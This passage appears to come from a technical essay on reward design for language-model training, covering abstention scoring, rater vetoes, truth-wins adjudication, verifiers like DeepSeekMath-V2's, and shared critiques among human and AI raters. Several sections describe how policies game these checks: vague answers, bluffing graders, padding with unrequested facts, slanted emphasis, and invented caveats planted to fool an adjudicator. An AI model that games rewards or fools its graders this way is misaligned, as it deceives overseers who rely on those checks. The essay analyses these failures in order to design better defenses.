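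Small changes in the reward for abstaining can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a model with 2 billion parameters almost never abstained on medical questions when abstaining earned −0.5, but abstained on every question when it earned 0.3. A larger model abstained on 41 per cent of questions at 0.3.

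A policy can game a scoring rule for abstention by answering vaguely instead of abstaining. If a grader accepts "sometime in autumn" as correct, the policy earns the full point at little risk, whatever the value of t. It can also bluff, because AI graders sometimes mark incorrect bluffs as correct, as Kalai and colleagues note. Under KARL's reward, a model that knows nothing about a yes-or-no question would still lose reward for saying so, because eight blind guesses include a right one over 99 per cent of the time.

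### Paying for usefulness and detail

Developers could require an answer to meet a minimum standard of usefulness before it receives any reward. If the standard is a number of claims, the policy does best under a veto by making exactly that many and choosing the safest ones. In a drug summary, those might be the drug's name, its manufacturer and the year of the trial.

A reward for each correct claim gives the policy a reason to go further. Suppose an answer that survives the veto earns 1 plus a bonus b for each of its m claims, and a rejected answer earns nothing. The expected reward is (1 + bm)(1 − q)ᵐⁿ. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the best number of claims:

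m = 1/(−n log(1 − q)) − 1/b.

With five raters and q = 0.01, the first term is about 20. A bonus of 0.1 therefore makes ten claims the best choice, while a bonus of 0.05 is too small to justify even one. No bonus makes it worthwhile to include more than 20. With fifteen raters that maximum falls to about seven, so a developer who enlarges the panel to catch more errors also reduces how many claims an answer can include before adding more stops being worthwhile.

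The policy can also collect the bonus with facts that nobody asked for. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on combinations of three rewards: the share of claims that were correct, the number of correct claims, and whether an AI judge preferred the answer to one from the original model. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o, a different judge, preferred the trained model's answer:

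| Reward | Claims correct (%) | Correct claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Accuracy and preference | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

Rewarding detail produced more correct claims but the least helpful answers, because the model padded its answers with general facts. In an early experiment, a model that knew little about the lawyer Leon Wildes called him an immigration attorney, then explained immigration law. The preference reward restored the win rate.

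Rewarding accuracy alone did not make these answers less detailed, but accuracy is an average, not a veto. The formula may have helped prevent this because it divides the number of correct claims by the total number of claims plus one. An answer with a single claim scores 0.5 if that claim is correct, while an answer with nine claims scores 0.9 if all are correct.

Wang and colleagues tried similar remedies with their stricter reward. When they rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's answer, the answers became longer but less accurate than under the alternatives they tested. When they asked a judge which of the two answers was more informative, regardless of accuracy, the number of claims hardly rose. They suspect the judge still favored the shorter, more accurate answers.

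Checklists of desired content have the same weakness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that even when a strong judge applied the checklist, a trained model could win on it but lose when similar judges compared whole answers. The checklist rewarded coverage more directly than it penalized wordiness, factual drift and irrelevance. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) counters padding by also requiring each part of an answer to be necessary and correct.

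Rewarding specifics is most dangerous when nobody knows the answer. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the evidence didn't support a definite figure, but a response that asserted a probability of exactly 0.0 per cent scored 64 points more than the honest one.

### Letting raters object to vagueness

Raters could veto vague answers if vagueness counted as a defect. In the earlier four-answer example, each rater flagged the precise answer 10 per cent of the time and the vague one 2 per cent. The vague answer would lose its advantage if each rater also objected to its vagueness about 8 per cent of the time.

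*ClaimDiff-RL* tested a version of this remedy. Its judge treats hedging as an error when the image is clear, and a separate formula lowers the reward for captions that use too many phrases such as "possibly" or "might be". The formula reduced such phrases from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words, but the captions were no more complete, missing 0.80 facts on average with it and 0.76 without it.

A policy can avoid every phrase on a banned list by leaving the detail out or by stating a guess as a fact. It can also confidently make claims that nothing could refute, such as "Individual responses to the drug vary." Raters might veto honest doubt, because "too few to tell" can look like evasion to someone who hasn't read the trial. They need to see the evidence before they judge whether the caution is excessive.

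### Requiring each veto to name a defect

A rater who has to name a defect can't veto an answer on a vague feeling. If this requirement halved the false-flag rate in the 20-claim example, from 1 to 0.5 per cent per claim, the full summary's chance of passing would rise from 37 to 61 per cent. Cutting half of the claims would achieve the same gain, but would lose information.

The requirement could also make vagueness safer, because it's easier to point to a wrong figure than to a missing one. To counter this, developers would have to accept objections such as "The summary leaves out the number of strokes", and raters may not agree on which omissions matter. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, two AI judges' counts had a correlation of 0.54 for invented details but only 0.33 for missing facts. Without a human-written caption for comparison, one of the judges found 0.44 missing facts per caption instead of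 0.80. Raters with a reference answer or a list of key facts would probably notice more omissions.

Raters can game the requirement to name a defect, too, by citing a trivial one or inventing one. Huang and colleagues found that a weak AI judge of proofs can produce specific objections that are nearly all nonsense. The requirement therefore protects precise answers only if someone checks that the defect is real and serious enough to justify a rejection.

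## Letting one proven objection decide

The truth-wins rule, which rejects an output on a single upheld objection, takes its name from research on how groups solve problems. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished intellective problems, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from judgmental ones, such as questions of taste. The easier it is to demonstrate that an answer is correct, the fewer members need to favor it at first for the group to adopt it.

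*Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025) describes the patterns that Laughlin proposed. On a typical judgmental problem, a group adopts an answer if two thirds of its members already favour it. On an intellective problem, one correct member can be enough, a pattern called truth wins. In a weaker pattern, truth-supported wins, a second member must also have found the answer.

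### What makes an answer demonstrable

Laughlin and Ellis set out the conditions in 1986. The group's members must share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who can't solve it must know enough to recognize a correct solution. The member who has solved it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution to the others.

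The wrong figure in the drug summary meets these conditions easily, because a rater can point to the table and anyone can read it. A rater who only feels that the summary is too optimistic has nothing to demonstrate. Whether an error can be demonstrated also depends on the audience. If a summary claims a benefit that the trial was too small to support, a statistician can prove the error to another statistician, but perhaps not to a general reader.

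### Arguments and confidence

People who are right are often more confident, so a group that seems to follow the best argument may just be following its most confident member. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) ran several experiments to separate the effect of arguments from that of confidence.

In one experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three short problems that tempt people into a wrong answer. Each student then read a printed argument by an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident that person had been. Students who had a wrong answer and read an argument for the correct one switched in 18 of 40 cases, while students who had the correct answer and read an argument for a wrong one switched in none of 35.

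In a larger online experiment, 166 people gave the usual wrong answer to a logic puzzle. After reading one argument for the right answer, 39 per cent of them changed their minds, and the most confident were no less likely to change. In a control experiment, the researchers altered the puzzle so that the same argument was no longer valid, and only one of 26 people was persuaded by it.

Trouche and colleagues also had Swiss students solve the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Alone, 22 per cent got it right, compared with 63 per cent after discussion. All 11 groups with at least one correct member adopted the correct answer, including five in which only one member had found it. In four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong. (The researchers excluded a few groups, including one that had a correct member but rejected the puzzle's assumption that everyone is either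 married or unmarried.)

### When the correct member loses

The pattern was weaker in an experiment with French ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, the correct answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 groups where someone had found it, but on a third problem it prevailed in only 8 of 13. In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many children think buying the stamp back at a higher price cancels the first gain, which leaves €10.

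Trouche and colleagues suggest that some children could calculate the right answer but couldn't explain what was wrong with the tempting one. Confidence then mattered more. In four groups, the children with the correct answer were less confident on average than those with another answer, and they convinced only one of the four. A rater may have the same trouble with a fluent but wrong output. Giving the correct figure is not always enough, because the adjudicator also needs to see why the output's reasoning fails.

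A correct member may also say nothing. Trouche and colleagues cite a study by Aramovich and Larson in which people who were the only ones with the right answer tended not to voice it if they lacked confidence.

Massolo and Traversi had 24 groups of Argentine students decide whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. When just one member had been right beforehand, the group got the answer right only 27 per cent of the time. Since there were only two possible answers, some of those members may have guessed, and so had no proof to show the others. By the researchers' count, the "truth wins" rule matched 78.6 per cent of the 192 group answers and the "truth-supported wins" rule matched 77.1 per cent, a difference of only three answers.

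A second study used arguments about abortion, and majority rule described the groups' correct answers better than "truth wins" did. But lone correct members prevailed in 7 of 17 cases, a higher rate than with the neutral arguments, so these small samples don't show that a divisive subject makes a lone member less persuasive.

Rejecting a wrong answer may take less support than recognizing a right one. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems that required inferring a rule. The groups were as good as the second-best individual at recognizing correct hypotheses, but as good as the best individual at rejecting implausible ones. A single counterexample can refute a rule, whereas confirming one takes more evidence, so raters who look for errors have the easier task.

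### An algorithm with an adjudicator

A panel of raters can follow the truth-wins pattern without any discussion:

1. Each rater lists objections to the output, naming the passage and the evidence against it.
2. An adjudicator checks each objection against that evidence, without being told how many raters raised it or how sure they were.
3. The panel rejects the output if the adjudicator upholds at least one objection.

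The adjudicator can be a person, an AI judge or a program, and serves the same function as an ally in a group. Requiring a second rater to object as well would make the rule much weaker. In the earlier drug-trial example, the panel of five rejected the subtle error 38 per cent of the time. Requiring upheld objections from two raters would reduce that to 7 per cent, and would reduce false rejections of the precise answer from 5 to 0.1 per cent.

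The form of an objection affects how easily someone can check it. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) trains a model to find faults in images and has a second model check its explanations. Symbolic objections, such as a box drawn around the faulty area, combined with a change to the training objective, gave substantially better results than written ones.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 checks reported flaws

The most detailed example of this approach comes from mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained one model to write proofs and another, the verifier, to find flaws in them. The verifier lists the problems it finds, then gives the proof a score s′ of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

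At first, the verifier's reward depended on the format of its answer and on how close its score was to an expert's score s:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward had a loophole. The verifier could give a flawed proof the right score and earn full reward, even if the flaws it named didn't exist. The developers therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It checks whether each reported flaw is real and whether the flaws justify the score. The verifier's reward became

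R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of 0, 0.5 or 1. If some of the reported flaws are real and others aren't, the rating is 0.5. If none are real, it is 0, and so is the whole reward.

The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier that the verifier had trained against, so part of the increase could reflect analyses that satisfied the meta-verifier without being better.

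The meta-verifier judges only the objections that the verifier raises. It is told to accept an analysis that reports no flaws even if the proof has obvious ones, so R_score has to penalize the omission. *ScalePRM* (2025) asks its second-level critic to look for missed errors too.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so the developers automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
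2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes m checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of those checks confirm it.
3. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it if at least k analyses with that score are valid. If no analysis found a legitimate problem, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

The paper gives no values for n, m or k. With k = 1 the procedure resembles truth wins, and with k = 2 it resembles truth-supported wins. It still uses majority voting, but to decide whether a particular flaw is real rather than whether the proof seems good.

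To see how much k matters, suppose that n is 8, each analysis has a 20 per cent chance of finding a proof's one real flaw, and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes. If k is 1, the flaw determines the label 83 per cent of the time. If k is 2, that falls to 50 per cent, and about a third of the proofs are discarded or sent to an expert. In both cases, 17 per cent of the proofs are wrongly labelled 1 because no analysis finds the flaw. A majority vote of the eight analyses would detect the flaw only 1 per cent of the time.

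In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give a figure.

These labels trained the verifier, and the verifier's score then served as the reward for the model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own work. Leaving aside the format check, its reward was

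R = 0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z,

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the accuracy of the self-assessment multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of it. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a model that claimed the proof was perfect earns nothing, while one that accurately described the flaws earns 0.24. If a wrong proof fools the verifier, however, the model earns the full reward of 1 by calling it perfect.

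The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs. The results show that such a verifier can be good enough to guide a strong system, but they don't isolate what the checks on objections contributed. The system also used a great deal of computation. It ran up to 64 analyses of each candidate proof and stopped searching when one proof passed all 64.

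### NVIDIA's unanimous panel

At NVIDIA, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built on DeepSeek's method in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They largely kept its reward for proofs but dropped the part for self-assessment. Their training data for one model included 52,016 examples of checking a verifier's analysis or a self-assessment. In the search for proofs, however, two models judged each proof eight times, and the system accepted it only if all 16 judgments gave full marks, without checking any objections.

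The researchers tested this rule on 300 proofs, using a jury of three models from other companies as the reference:

| Full marks required | Wrong proofs accepted (%) | Correct proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4 | 30.9 |

The set contained unusually many difficult proofs with high scores, so the rates would differ on a more ordinary set. In a search, rejecting a correct proof mostly causes a delay, because the proof can still be revised or become the final submission. If the same rule set the reward in training, it would penalize four out of five of these correct proofs. An adjudicator who could reliably dismiss unfounded objections would lower that share.

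One of the proofs the panel accepted relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. All 16 judgments gave it full marks, as did eight more from a third model. An adjudicator couldn't have helped, because nobody had raised an objection to uphold.

### Training a model to recover minority answers

Another approach is to train a model to recognize when the majority is wrong. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to read eight attempts at a math problem and write a final answer, either by adopting one attempt or by combining parts of several. The model received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the known solution and 0 otherwise.

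The researchers trained on every set of attempts in which the most common answer was wrong, and added half as many sets in which it was right. Leaving out the easier sets, or including all that were available, produced a weaker model.

The results on four competitions, in per cent of problems solved, were:

| Competition | Majority vote | Same model, untrained | Trained model | At least one of eight attempts correct |
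|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.9 | 63.6 | 70.7 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| HMMT 2024 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 32.1 | 44.3 |

If one correct attempt were always enough, the success rate would match the last column. The trained model closed between a quarter and just over half the gap between majority voting and that column. Its advantage was largest when the attempts disagreed most.

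The method needs problems with known answers, but developers use raters mainly for tasks that lack known answers. A model trained on mathematics might also learn to weigh arguments in other fields, but these experiments covered only mathematics.

### Errors that nobody can prove

The truth-wins rule doesn't catch an error that no rater can demonstrate. A drug summary might state every figure correctly but dwell on the benefits and mention the side effects in half a sentence. Raters could agree that this is misleading but be unable to prove it to an adjudicator who looks for false statements. OpenAI's testers, who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, had the same difficulty.

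If developers reward only outputs with no proven objection, a policy can gain by replacing false figures with slanted emphasis. Written standards can let raters prove some of these errors. For example, if a standard requires every summary to give the rate of serious side effects, a rater can prove that a summary omits it. Standards for emphasis or tone are harder to write, and raters may still disagree about whether an output meets them.

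This rule also depends on the adjudicator knowing enough to recognize a valid objection. *The more the merrier?* explains that "truth wins" doesn't apply when people who couldn't solve a problem also can't recognize a correct solution. The majority may then not accept the right answer. A general-purpose AI judge might similarly dismiss a specialist's valid objection to a statistical method.

### Objections that only sound right

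An adjudicator can also uphold false objections. Trouche and colleagues discuss a study by Levin and Druyan in which children considered a physics problem about speed. The more confident children convinced the others of a wrong answer, perhaps with sensible arguments, because none of them had the concepts needed to see the mistake.

Each additional objection also raises the chance that a correct answer is rejected. If an adjudicator wrongly upholds one false objection in ten, seven independent false objections will get a correct answer rejected more than half the time. A rater or AI judge that can raise objections without penalty could therefore get almost any answer rejected.

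DeepSeek's reward discourages such objections by giving the verifier less when it makes them. Suppose an expert has given a proof 0.5 because of a minor flaw. If the verifier reports no problem and gives the proof a 1, R_score is 0.5 and R_meta is 1, so it earns 0.5. If it gives the proof a 0.5 and names the real flaw, it earns 1, but if the only flaw it names is imaginary, it earns nothing. Even when the verifier correctly predicts the 0.5 score, naming a flaw raises its expected reward only if the flaw is more than 50 per cent likely to be real. The reward therefore discourages some correct objections as well as unfounded ones.

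### The adjudicator as a target

Once the adjudicator's decisions affect the reward, training favours outputs that get past the adjudicator. A policy can gain as much by halving the chance that the adjudicator upholds an objection as by halving the chance that a rater raises one.

For example, the drug summary could wrongly give 4 per cent and add an invented note that this figure excludes side effects lasting less than a week. A careful rater might still point to the 14 per cent in the table, but an adjudicator who trusted the note would dismiss the objection.

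Automatic checkers can produce this kind of failure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a language model experiment in which the verifier's reward rose during training while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend. Even simple checkers can have exploitable errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that the reliability of widely used ones differed by 41 points, and that the size of an answer could trigger at least one kind of false approval every time.

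A second adjudicator offers little protection if it misses the same errors as the first. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, NVIDIA's system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Its own verifier had estimated about 32, and so had the outside jury of three models, even though nobody had trained the system against that jury. The discrepancy came from two problems on which the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to "a shared blind spot in model-based verification".

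Developers can reduce the risk by having the adjudicator check objections against the original source and disregard any defence in the output that the source doesn't support. They can also have people audit a random sample of decisions, including outputs that drew no objections. An audit of upheld objections alone would find false rejections but miss every error that passed.

### When no objection can be settled

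Sometimes an adjudicator can neither confirm nor dismiss an objection. The rule then needs a default, and the choice can change which answers training favours. Suppose five raters judge each of four answers about the drug:

- The precise correct answer draws an objection from one rater in ten. The adjudicator dismisses half of these and can't settle the rest.
- A provable error also draws an objection from one in ten. The adjudicator upholds half and can't settle the rest.
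- An unprovable error draws objections at the same rate, but the adjudicator can't settle any of them.
- The vague answer draws an objection from one rater in fifty. The adjudicator dismisses half and can't settle the rest.

The expected rewards are:

| Answer | Unsettled objections ignored | Unsettled objections cause rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Precise correct | 1.000 | 0.774 |
| Provable error | 0.774 | 0.590 |
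| Unprovable error | 1.000 | 0.590 |
| Vague | 1.000 | 0.951 |

If the panel ignores unsettled objections, the unprovable error gets the same reward as the correct answer. If the panel rejects answers with unsettled objections, the unprovable error loses its full reward, but the vague answer then scores clearly higher than the precise one. With β = 0.1, that difference multiplies the vague answer's odds by about 6.

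Discarding disputed outputs has almost the same effect as ignoring the objections. About 59 per cent of panels raise no objection to the unprovable error, and the other 41 per cent raise only objections that nobody can settle. If developers discard the disputed cases, every remaining verdict on the error is an approval, and a reward model trained on those verdicts would learn that such answers are always good.

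Sending disputed outputs to an expert avoids this if the expert can settle the objection. The expert would have to review 41 per cent of panel verdicts on the unprovable error, 23 per cent of those on the precise answer and 5 per cent of those on the vague one. Developers who can't get every disputed output reviewed could choose some at random and give each expert verdict more weight in training. If the expert reviewed one disputed output in ten, each verdict would count ten times. The average reward would then be the same as if the expert had reviewed them all, although it would vary more from one sample to the next.

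## Sharing critiques before raters vote

A truth-wins rule leaves the decision to an adjudicator. Developers can instead keep majority rule and let raters read one another's objections before they vote. A rater who missed an error may recognize it once another rater points it out, so sharing raises the catch rate.

### What one explanation does to a majority

Take the subtle error in the drug-trial example, which each of five raters catches with probability 0.1. Suppose the raters who see it explain it, and each of the others accepts a valid critique with probability 0.9, however many colleagues make the point. The outcome then depends mostly on whether anyone noticed:

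| Raters who notice | Probability | Chance that a majority rejects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.590 | 0 |
| One | 0.328 | 0.996 |
| Two | 0.073 | 0.999 |
| Three or more | 0.009 | 1 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives 0.408, so the majority rejects the wrong answer about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent when raters don't share critiques. Sharing makes this much difference because a single critic has to persuade only two of the other four raters to form a majority.

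Sharing critiques also spreads invalid ones. Suppose each rater misreads the table in a correct summary with probability 0.1, and each of the others accepts the resulting critique with probability 0.1. A lone mistaken critic then persuades at least two others 5.2 per cent of the time, and two mistaken critics persuade at least one other 27 per cent of the time. In total, the majority rejects 4.5 per cent of correct summaries, up from 0.9 per cent without sharing.

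After the exchange, a randomly chosen rater flags the wrong summary 38 per cent of the time and the correct one 13 per cent. Five independent raters who each caught 38 per cent of wrong summaries would reject only 28 per cent of them by majority vote. The panel does better because now either nobody flags the summary or nearly everyone does.

With the same acceptance rates for all four answers from the drug-trial example, the expected rewards are:

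| Answer | Majority, no exchange | Majority after exchange | Truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise correct | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.951 |
| Subtle error | 0.991 | 0.592 | 0.624 |
| Obvious error | 0.317 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| Vague | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.990 |

When raters share critiques before voting, majority rule works almost exactly like truth wins, with the raters as adjudicators. With β = 0.1 and the same starting shares as before, training leads to 50 per cent precise answers, 1 per cent subtle errors and 49 per cent vague answers under both rules.

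These results depend on how well raters judge critiques. In Trouche and colleagues' experiment, students accepted valid printed arguments 45 per cent of the time. At that rate, the majority would still reject 27 per cent of wrong summaries. But if raters accepted valid and invalid critiques equally often, the precise answer and the subtle error would again earn the same reward.

The benefit also depends on how common errors are. If 10 of 100 summaries have the subtle error and the other 90 are correct, sharing critiques leads raters to reject four more wrong summaries but also 3.3 more correct ones.

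### A protocol with two private verdicts

A developer could organize the exchange like this:

1. Each rater judges the output alone and records a verdict, the passage in question and the evidence for or against it.
2. If the verdicts differ, every rater receives all the reasons under pseudonyms. Each reason appears once, without a count of how many people gave it or how confident they were.
3. Raters check the cited evidence and may reply.
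4. Each rater privately gives a second verdict and names the reason that changed it, if any did. "Cannot be settled" is an allowed answer.
5. The developer stores both sets of verdicts and takes the majority of the second set as the label.

Most of these steps have precedents. In the Delphi method, an older procedure for expert forecasting, anonymous participants justify and revise their estimates over several rounds while a facilitator controls what they see. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea for online workers who classified texts. Under pseudonyms, workers discussed each case in two rounds, in groups of three with exactly one dissenter. They then revised their verdicts without seeing each other's revisions, and could declare a case irresolvable. The paper concludes that discussion can improve accuracy, but that whether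 a group resolves a case depends on why its members disagreed and on how much and how well they argue.

They also anticipated that workers might guess the popular answer at the start to avoid discussions, so they gave extra classification tasks to anyone with few disputed cases to fill the time. But their chat window showed a summary of the votes, which a developer could leave out to discourage copying.

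Keeping the first verdicts lets developers measure how the shared critiques changed raters' votes. The second verdicts alone can't show whether five raters each found an error or one found it and the other four accepted that rater's critique. If developers mix in outputs whose errors, if any, they already know, they can count how often a valid critique turns an approval into a flag and how often an invalid critique does the same to a correct output, which are the two acceptance rates in the calculation above.

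### Copying and the loss of independence

Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, tested whether talking improves majority decisions. They put 250 students in Pittsburgh into groups of five, which decided by majority vote whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true. Some groups voted straight away, and others could chat for up to three minutes first. Every member earned a dollar if the group was right. The researchers sorted the statements by how many participants had judged them correctly beforehand.

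| Statements | Individual votes right, no chat → chat (%) | Group decisions right, no chat → chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77 → 81 | 92 → 83 |
| Medium | 52 → 57 | 52 → 56 |
| Hard | 33 → 44 | 22 → 44 |

Hard statements most resemble subtle errors. Chatting doubled the groups' success on them, although the groups still got more than half wrong. On easy statements, individual votes became slightly more accurate but group decisions became less accurate. Burdea and Woon suggest that discussing an easy statement can create confusion and doubt.

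The table also points to a simpler cause, which is that the five members of a group voted much like one person after a chat. Between 65 and 70 per cent of their votes were unanimous, compared with 15 to 20 per cent without a chat, and groups were right about as often as individual voters at every level of difficulty. Voting alike helps when most members would have been wrong, but removes the advantage of a majority when most would have been right.

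Some of the agreement came from members copying each other. In one chat about the false statement that the number of unauthorized immigrants in the United States had risen since 2007, four members each reported having answered "true", and no one said anything else.

A group's accuracy was also related to which members started out right. With other measured factors held constant, a group was about 28 percentage points more likely to be right if its most talkative member had started with the right belief, and 27 points more likely if its most confident member had. The number of members who had started out right made little difference. Groups whose chats had a larger share of bare opinions made worse decisions, but a larger share of facts and arguments had no clear effect. These are correlations within the chat groups, so they don't prove that talkative members caused the result. But they suggest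 that a rater who has checked the table needs protection from the influence of one who only sounds sure.

Showing raters only each other's votes may be worse than letting them discuss the question. Burdea and Woon cite an experiment by Morton, Piovesan and Tyran in which people learned how similar groups had voted. This information helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones, the opposite of discussion's effect. When only one of five raters notices a subtle error, that rater learns from the tally that the other four disagree, and the other four get no reason to look again.

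The five-rater model assumes that each rater decides independently whether to accept a critique. If that holds, a larger panel becomes useful again. With fifteen raters, the majority rejects 79 per cent of wrong summaries and only 0.3 per cent of correct ones, because a mistaken critic has to persuade many raters separately.

Suppose instead that a panel's members all react the same way to the critiques they see, accepting valid ones 90 per cent of the time and invalid ones 10 per cent of the time. With five raters, this changes little. The majority rejects 37 per cent of wrong summaries and 4.9 per cent of correct ones. With fifteen, it rejects 71 per cent of wrong summaries but also 7.9 per cent of correct ones, about 26 times as many correct ones as when raters judge critiques independently. Private second verdicts reduce copying, but they don't help if the same fluent, invalid critique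 fools everyone.

### Discussing what everyone already knows

Groups tend to spend their time discussing information that all members share. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in the 1980s. Each member receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the group can find the best option only by pooling the unshared facts.

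Part of the problem is that a point is more likely to come up when more raters know it. Suppose each rater independently has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any point they know. A point that all five know then has an 83 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁵), compared with 30 per cent for a point that only one knows. If all five raters noticed the drug summary's clumsy opening sentence and only one compared the side-effect figure with the table, an open chat is far more likely to cover the sentence than the figure.

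Collecting written reasons before the exchange reduces this imbalance, because every rater has to list what they found and the developer circulates all of it. Listing each point once also stops the clumsy sentence from appearing five times. But raters still choose which points to discuss, and may prefer ones they don't have to check.

### Crowd workers who argue

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, exchange written arguments. The workers decided whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place, which is harder than it sounds. Under the official guidelines, for instance, a national politician counts as having lived in the country, but working in a place does not count as living there. Some workers justified their answers. Others then read an argument for the answer they had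 rejected and could change their answers.

At equal cost, the full procedure was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a simple majority and 64 per cent for a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability. But in an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong answer because of a good one, so the researchers kept only workers whose explanations scored as relatively complex on a readability formula.

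They also showed workers arguments for both sides before the first verdict. This did not make the workers more likely to choose the right answer, which is another reason to collect a private verdict first.

The writer of a prepared argument can't respond to each reader's particular mistake. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) paired workers who disagreed and let them argue in a chat window. On the same kind of task, discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while reading one prepared counterargument raised it by 6.8. On a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, where a prepared argument would have to refute every alternative, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent.

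Based on the transcripts, the researchers attributed 79 per cent of the changes workers made to their answers in the sentence task to a convincing argument and 18 per cent to a better understanding of the rules. Simply citing a rule didn't make a pair more likely to agree on the correct answer.

But the conditions were favourable. Workers had to pass a test and had practised recognizing good justifications. The questions had agreed answers, and in the word puzzle, workers earned extra for ending a discussion with the right one. The samples were small, with 12 workers on the puzzle and between 9 and 16 in each discussion group on the sentence task. Chen and colleagues found little benefit from selecting workers by the complexity of their writing, so that part of the earlier result may not carry over to other pools of workers.

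### Critiques written by a model

A language model can supply the critiques when none of the raters would have noticed the error. In 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that people found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. In 2024, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, described training a model to critique code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

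Raters could trust some later models much more than others. In Huang and colleagues' tests on proofs, a strong model's objections were rarely nonsense, while a weaker model's nearly always were.

A model's critique also reaches every rater, so it can lead them all to make the same mistake. Suppose five raters read the same critique and don't talk to each other. If the critique is valid and each rater who missed the error accepts the critique with probability 0.9, a majority rejects the wrong summary 99 per cent of the time. If the critique is invented and each rater accepts it with probability 0.1, a majority rejects the correct summary 5 per cent of the time. But if raters trust the model enough to accept 40 per cent of invented critiques, that figure rises to 43 per cent.

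Developers can limit the damage by collecting raters' private verdicts before anyone sees the model's critique, and by requiring the critique to quote the passage and the source. They could also use critics from different model families, which are less likely to all invent the same objection.

### AI judges who read each other's reasons

The whole exchange can take place among AI judges. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model judged the same item, read all the judges' responses and judged again, for up to ten rounds. They stopped early if they all agreed, and otherwise the majority decided.

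Discussion beat a majority vote without discussion in 15 of 22 combinations of model and dataset, did worse in six and tied in one. Many of the differences were smaller than the reported errors. Some of the larger ones, in per cent of verdicts that were correct, were:

| Model and dataset | Majority vote | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, LLMBar | 77.75 | 81.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LLMBar | 66.22 | 69.81 |
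| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 62.39 | 58.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIG-Bench | 81.80 | 74.00 |

Hu and colleagues prove that discussion should beat the initial majority vote if at least one judge starts from the right interpretation of the task and the judges' responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. They acknowledge that judges who copy each other or share strong biases may violate the independence assumption. The six losses show that the guarantee doesn't hold in every real panel.

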